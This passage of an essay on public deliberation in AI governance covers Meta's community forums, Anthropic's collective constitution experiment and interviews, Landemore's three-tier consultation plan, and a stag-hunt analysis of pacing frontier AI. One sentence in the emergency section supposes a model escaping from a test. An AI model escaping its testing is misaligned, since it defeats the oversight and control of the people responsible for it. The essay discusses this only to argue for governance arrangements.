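The next forum, in October 2023, was about what principles should guide AI chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About a third were interested in taking part, and 1,545 did. The researchers weighted the results to match each population and say they apply to whole countries. That is a little optimistic, because nine out of ten of the people interviewed did not take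 part, and weighting has the same limits as the quotas used for citizens' assemblies.

Opinions changed most clearly on whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to improve its service. The table gives the percentage in favour before and after deliberation.

| A chatbot should use past conversations... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
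| if the user is informed | 78 → 78 | 77 → 74 | 73 → 84 | 67 → 75 |
| if the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |

Deliberation made participants less cautious on at least one question. The share of American participants who wanted a chatbot to identify itself as AI in every reply fell from 34 to 19 percent, as more came to prefer occasional reminders or a single notice at sign-up.

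Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* says the findings guided the company's user notifications and its approach to chatbot memory, and helped a design team choose a more neutral default style for AI agents. It cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users know about it. The table supports this, although people liked the idea best when they could also delete their history. But Meta had good commercial reasons to build chatbots with memory anyway, so it is hard to say whether the forum changed the decision or merely endorsed it.

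In 2024, Meta held a forum with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They favoured AI agents that are adapted to local culture, and agents that remember conversations, provided that users have control. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* calls these findings helpful but names no product that changed because of them. The lab's announcement of the results, *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, said that Meta would disclose more about how it used the forums and support independent research on the data, and that the lab would call past participants to tell them what had happened. A forum on AI agents in November 2025 had 503 participants from India and the United States, and Microsoft, PayPal and several other companies took part.

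Meta's forums have become much smaller overall, mostly because they cover fewer countries. The number of participants per country has not fallen in the same way, averaging about 200 in 2022, nearly 390 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 250 in 2025. The forums still support decent national samples but no longer come close to a global deliberation.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that promotes public involvement in technology, to see what would happen if ordinary Americans supplied the principles.

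Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults for *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), using a modified version of Polis. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements about how an AI should behave before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that the training method could not fulfil.

Polis then sorted the participants into two groups, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off to yield 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. Finally, they merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became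 "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring does prevent the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But it protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to treat them as a group, and two groups can't represent every minority in the United States.

In this kind of training, an AI picks whichever of two answers better fits a principle, and the model learns from those choices which answers to prefer. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

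The public model showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test for social stereotypes. The two scored about the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public model, 72.4 for the other) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public model was slightly worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, whether conservative or liberal. The researchers think this is because the public's demand for impartiality made it refuse more often to give an opinion, in which case it was probably doing what people had asked.

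This is good evidence that public input need not make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model followed the public's principles, because Huang and colleagues did not measure how closely it followed each one. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated this for any model trained on a constitution.

The participants also did not deliberate, since they only voted on one another's statements. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public decision-making, argues that they knew too little about language models. It cites vague contributions such as "AI should be more convenient". The researchers had tried to avoid this problem by excluding people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, but that made the sample less representative of the public.

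The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic did not repeat the process for the new constitution it published in January 2026. Landemore says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that a small internal team wrote that document with help from the model and a few outside experts.

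Anthropic has instead asked many more people broader questions. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked about their hopes and fears about AI, followed up on their answers and later sorted the interviews into categories. The most common hope was to do better work (19 percent), and the most common worry was unreliable AI (27 percent).

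The interviews were a technical achievement, especially compared with France's struggle to make sense of the contributions to its Great National Debate. But they closely resemble the AI-compiled opinions that Landemore rejects as a substitute for deliberation. Participants spoke only to an AI, all of them already used Claude, and the questions were about their personal hopes and concerns rather than rules for Claude.

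Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, including non-users. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Anthropic writes that companies should not set AI's direction alone, and that measuring the public's hopes and concerns will help companies meet them. Companies would still decide how to meet those hopes and concerns.

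### Can Landemore trust the companies?

Landemore was hopeful at first. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (June 2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang called OpenAI's programme "a welcome invitation" and cited Meta's metaverse forum as evidence that a global deliberation was feasible. Even then, they thought the United Nations, rather than companies, should commission the process, with AI leaders among several groups designing it.

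She was much more critical when Democracy Technologies interviewed her after Meta's 2023 forum. She said she felt "torn", because the people running these programmes were sincere but their companies' incentives were "completely misaligned with the common good". She said Meta had spent only a third as much on its second large forum and would probably stop if it saw no profit. Although she knew some of the organisers, she couldn't find out what had happened to the recommendations. To her, the effort sounded increasingly like "a big PR push". She concluded that platforms for public deliberation would need public funding.

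Meta has since answered part of this complaint by publishing the results and describing some of their effects. But its descriptions are brief, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

In the August 2026 essay, Landemore nevertheless appeals to the heads of all three companies. She tells Sam Altman of OpenAI to "finish what you started", asks Mark Zuckerberg to turn Meta's forums into a permanent global institution, and wants Dario Amodei to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to the public. She would prefer a global deliberation held in person if the world had a few years, but she thinks it may not, and that no government can reach a billion people as quickly as these companies can. Their consultations would be the first stage of a longer plan in which governments and the UN take over.

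These positions are more consistent than they look. She has always wanted public authorities to lead, and a company with bad incentives may still own the only suitable infrastructure. She can also consistently think both that Meta's participants deliberated well and that Meta used the results mainly for publicity.

However, her latest appeal depends on the companies' goodwill, which she had earlier said nobody should count on, and she doesn't argue that their incentives have improved. She also says that Anthropic has already proved that a mass consultation can produce a constitution and "that it can scale", which goes beyond the evidence. About 1,000 people supplied the principles for a constitution, but the interviews with about 81,000 people did not lead to one, and no company has yet produced a constitution from a consultation of that size.

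The bigger gap is that Landemore asks governments to commit to acting on the results but doesn't clearly ask companies to do the same. Without that commitment, consulting a billion people could be the same public relations exercise on a larger scale. A company could at least agree beforehand to let outsiders set the questions, to publish the answers and to explain publicly why it rejected any recommendation. OpenAI did some of this in 2025, when it released its data and described which kinds of proposal it had turned down, but it still chose the prompts and judged the proposals itself.

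## How would Landemore give the public a say over AI?

Landemore first proposed a worldwide process in June 2023, with Andrew Sorota, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. A month earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the psychologist Gary Marcus had told the US Congress that AI needed a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. Landemore and her colleagues objected that neither man had mentioned the public.

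Landemore and her co-authors wanted the United Nations to commission a global citizens' assembly, which would agree on boundaries for AI and draw up a universal bill of rights. Local assemblies would then write policies to fit their own laws and politics. Everyone else could contribute ideas online. Former members of citizens' assemblies would help govern the process, with a balance between the global North and South.

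This division of labour is sensible because people from every part of the world may be able to agree on what AI must never do, but they could hardly write each country's employment law. The best precedent the three authors found was the Conference on the Future of Europe, which in 2021 and 2022 combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with national panels and a multilingual website. Five million people visited the website, and 700,000 took part in events. But the European Union could act on the results through its existing parliament and common laws, which have no global equivalent.

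Landemore also proposed giving ordinary people formal power over an AI company, which her later three-stage plan does not do. In *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, an article for Democracy Without Borders ahead of the 2024 Davos meeting, she and Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation revived an idea she had developed with a colleague, John Tasioulas. A citizens' assembly with members from all over the world would replace OpenAI's appointed board members or sit alongside them.

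By August 2026, Landemore thought there might not be enough time for a global assembly, which takes years. The previous month, more than 200 economists and AI researchers had warned in a statement, "We Must Act Now", that AI might become radically more powerful within a decade. They urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, but gave the public no role. In her new plan, Landemore kept the assemblies but added two faster stages before them, which she calls tiers, to get at least an interim answer from the public in case time ran out.

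### First, a consultation through chatbots

Anyone who uses a major chatbot could take part in the first tier. OpenAI and Meta each report about a billion monthly users, and Google more than 900 million. The chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would combine the answers into a short statement that most people could accept. Landemore credits the idea of a global constitution made this way to Michiel Bakker, one of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine.

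A billion people is only about an eighth of humanity, and most of them wouldn't answer. Landemore puts Claude's users in the tens of millions, and about 81,000 of them accepted Anthropic's invitation to an interview. If the invitation reached 20 million people, 0.4 percent replied. The same rate among a billion users would produce four million replies, or one for every 2,000 people on Earth. That sample would be huge but still self-selected. The platforms she lists are also all American, so Chinese companies would have to join before the consultation could be called global.

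Landemore concedes that a document produced this way would have limited legitimacy. She defends it by noting that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of throwing the constitutions away. This shows that people can repair a flawed founding document, but by her own account two centuries of wider voting rights have not given ordinary people the power to rule.

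Landemore also worries about the models that would write the statement. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with people in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society. The models also tended to understate the world's moral diversity. Landemore's main precaution is to report results by region. Western users might stress privacy and caution, for example, while users in India and Africa might care more about development and control of their own data. Regional reporting would avoid a misleading global average, but it would not remove the bias if the same models summarised every region.

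It is also hard to know how a model turned millions of answers into one text. If a single model writes a single draft, she says, nobody outside the company has an independent record to check it against. A debate among several models would leave a record of the positions considered and dropped, though a few companies would still control all the models. Researchers could also use interpretability tools to look inside the models. She doesn't think any of this is enough, because legitimacy depends on reasons that people can understand and evaluate. A model's written reasons may also differ from the process that produced its draft. It would help to have a random sample of participants compare the draft with what they had said, an inexpensive test that she doesn't propose.

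### Then people talk to each other

In the second tier, people would deliberate online in real time, with AI facilitators. They would test the chatbots' draft, replace the parts they rejected after discussion, and correct the models' justifications with their own. This would address the main defect of the first tier, in which people speak only to a machine and never have to answer anyone who disagrees.

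Landemore treats Meta's 2022 forum as a preview, but a Taiwanese assembly in 2024 is in some ways a better one. The government had to respond to a flood of fraudulent deepfake advertisements but did not want to censor the internet. As Tang tells it, organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do, then chose a group of 447 people that matched the wider population. They met online at 44 tables of about ten. An AI showed transcripts, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. A table could put forward a proposal only if everyone there could live with it.

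That rule worked well for scam advertisements, where most people want roughly the same thing, but it could work badly for deciding whether to halt some kinds of AI development. As Tang says, the most drastic proposals never get past the table, so one firm opponent in ten could block a halt even if a halt were right. A global deliberation would need a way to pass on strong minority views as well as agreed ones.

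Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine that published Landemore's plan, gives another example in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*. He says Engaged California, a deliberation platform run by the state government, is in effect already carrying out the second tier on AI and work. The platform can test the format, but not whether the format works across countries with different languages and governments.

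Landemore doesn't say how organisers would choose the participants. If they invited chatbot users and took whoever came, the reasoning would improve in the second tier, but its membership would be skewed in the same way as the first tier's. A lottery like Taiwan's would reduce the skew and add little time.

### Then come the assemblies

The third tier is close to the 2023 proposal. Local and national citizens' assemblies would meet in every country and region, with referendums where possible. Their conclusions would go to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts. These assemblies would have more time and a wider range of people than the faster tiers, and they would add a public record that no AI company controls.

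Tang had described a similar combination in a conversation published by Taiwan's digital ministry, moda, that included randomly selected assemblies, open meetings for the great majority who are not selected, and more direct democracy. Tang also called the consensus of a random assembly "provably scale-free", meaning that 1,000 people would tend to agree on the same thing as 100,000. Statistics supports this for average opinions, but not for the wording of a text. If Tang is right, Landemore's worldwide network, like her rotating assemblies, would serve mainly to include more people.

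Governments would have to pay for the third tier, give it official standing and commit to acting on the results. Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly and to guarantee that a process started by companies doesn't end up belonging to them. She gives no budget and no rule for what the global assembly should do when national ones disagree, as her example of privacy and development suggests they often would.

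### What force would the result have?

Landemore compares the finished constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, and a state that broke it would lose some of its reputation. She admits that many countries violate the declaration daily, but thinks an imperfect norm is more useful than none because it gives a coalition something to organise around.

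The comparison is fair about what declarations can do, but it fits badly with her reason for hurrying. She says the declaration took on weight "over decades", which is too slow if there isn't time for a proper global assembly. It also started with the support of the UN member governments that adopted it in 1948, while a chatbot constitution would start without the backing of any state.

She also suggests stronger incentives to take part. Countries that refused could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. But a declaration wouldn't be enough to cut off chips. The countries and companies that supply them would have to do it, at some loss to themselves, and the United States would have to agree to penalties that might one day apply to it.

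### Racing as a stag hunt

The three-tier plan concerns what AI is for. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang take up the narrower and more urgent question of how anyone could slow its development. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

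Landemore and Tang argue that the race will go on anyway, because there are two races, one inside the other. American companies race each other, and the United States races China. Companies and officials who oppose binding rules say China would win if America slowed down, so the race between states provides an excuse for the race between companies.

Landemore and Tang think such a race is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. All the hunters would rather share the stag, and they chase a hare only when they stop trusting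 the others.

Some invented numbers make the logic clearer. The table shows what one side gets from each combination of choices.

| Our choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

Racing yields 3 whatever the rival does. Pacing yields 4 if the rival also paces and nothing otherwise, so its average value is 4 times the probability that the rival will pace. Pacing is better only if that probability is above 75 percent. With more players, the probability must be higher for each rival, because pacing yields nothing if even one of them races. Someone facing four rivals who decide independently would need to be about 93 percent confident that each will pace.

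In this game, each side needs only good evidence that the others are keeping their word, so nobody has to force anyone to cooperate. Landemore and Tang say this takes verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators could supply the verification, but those who work for the companies and judge them against the companies' own limits will not convince a rival company, let alone a rival government.

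Now suppose that racing while the rival paces is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the leader gains a military advantage. Racing is then better whether the rival paces (5 against 4) or races (3 against 0). The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance alone can't solve it, because even a side that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing. Someone would have to impose a penalty of more than 1 on whoever races alone.

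Verification could still help in this second game if it worked quickly. Once monitors caught one side cheating, the other could go back to racing, leaving both with 3 points. The cheat would have gained 1 point in one round but would lose 1 point in every later round, so the losses would soon exceed the gain. This works only if there are later rounds, and a short lead might settle the contest if AI begins to automate its own development.

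Which game the world is in therefore depends partly on what its leaders believe. Landemore and Tang think a lone racer gains only a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the racer. President Trump seems to disagree. He responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A leader who believes that would have a reason to speed up if there were proof that China had slowed down.

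Tang had also put more weight on rules only eight days earlier. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Tang wrote that if companies rely on voluntary pledges, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. The essay's model is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Investors made managers switch refrigerants only after the treaty set a date for phasing out the old ones. This approach is compatible with the stag hunt if states adopt the rules willingly and then check on each other. But it is in tension with the joint essay's claim that the way out is assurance rather than coercion, because the Montreal deadline worked by making companies expect that they would have to comply.

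Neither author wants to stop everything. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang told a Japanese news programme that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating and receive the computing power that would otherwise go into systems beyond our understanding. Somebody would still have to decide which systems are beyond our understanding.

### Could a citizens' assembly be the witness?

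Landemore and Tang want the credible witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. This has some appeal because people chosen by lottery have no shares to protect or election to win, and neither the US nor the Chinese government would have appointed them.

But independence from governments would be hard to achieve. Organisers can't draw a random sample of Chinese citizens, or let them speak freely, unless the Chinese government allows it. If it did, Americans might suspect that it had chosen or coached those members. The assembly's makeup could also cause trouble, because 1,000 members matching the world's population would include about 170 Chinese and about 40 Americans. It is difficult to imagine an American president slowing down the country's AI industry because that assembly recommended it, or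 a Chinese leader doing so because foreign volunteers and people chosen by lottery said it was safe.

Members would also depend on experts for the facts, because they could not inspect a model or a data centre and tell whether a company had broken its promise. They could hear the evaluators in public, question them and say whether the answers were convincing. Those hearings might make good evidence more believable, but they could not supply evidence that was missing.

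An assembly is better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman as saying the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Knowing how models work doesn't qualify anyone to make that trade for other people. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), Landemore likewise argued that officials, experts and companies should not be the only ones to decide AI's purpose and limits.

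Emergencies need a different arrangement. If a model escapes from a test, specialists have to find out within hours what happened, possibly using information that would be dangerous to publish. An assembly that meets over several weekends can't do that. It could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, such as ordering a company to shut a system down, and review afterwards whether they stayed within those limits. For pacing, this would mean citizens set the acceptable level of risk, engineers turn it into measurable thresholds, and evaluators check them. The engineers' step would need oversight, because their choice of threshold can change the citizens' decision without anyone noticing.

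None of this gives the assembly power to punish. It might not need that power in a true stag hunt, but in the second game its verdict would matter only if governments had already agreed on what would happen to a country that failed the test.

### How have governments and companies responded?

Some of the demand for action has come from inside the industry. In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort. Landemore and Tang describe this as a call for an international slowdown and put the number of signatories at over 1,300. In the more cautious wording quoted in SayIt's *2026 07 31 civic wave* (2026), the signatories ask for help developing the "technical and governance tools" needed to set the pace.

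The Trump administration rejected a slowdown in September, although Trump said guardrails were possible. At the end of the month he had lunch with AI executives at the White House. Austin complains that a handful of executives and officials are making the important decisions in private, with no political accountability.

Amodei and Altman went further than the government, but they promised access for evaluators rather than a role for citizens. Amodei also spoke of "democratic coordination", and Gardels is encouraged by a remark by Anthropic's new head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, that "democracies must set the terms" on which AI advances. Cuéllar helped design Engaged California, so he may well have citizens in mind. But "democracies" could equally mean democratic governments, and perhaps only those on one side of the race with China.

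American opinion is closer to Landemore and Tang's position. Hendrix found five national polls in 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The range is wide partly because the questions differed. The law scholar Kevin Frazier warns in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that polls indicate only broadly what people would think of particular proposals. An assembly could ask what people would give up for a slower pace, and whether they would still want it if China refused to slow down.

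Campaigners have been trying to organise such assemblies for several years. Landemore and Wilson hoped to see a permanent global citizens' assembly launched at a UN summit in September 2024. That month, Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out five ways of involving the public in AI governance. One was a global assembly chosen by lottery, with self-organised community assemblies around it. A more modest option was for regional panels and public delegates to contribute to scientific reports and international summits.

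Connected by Data, a British campaign group, is now interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to international AI governance. About 30 organisations support it, including Wilson's Iswe Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and published recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. It is starting with the lowest and slowest of Landemore's three tiers.
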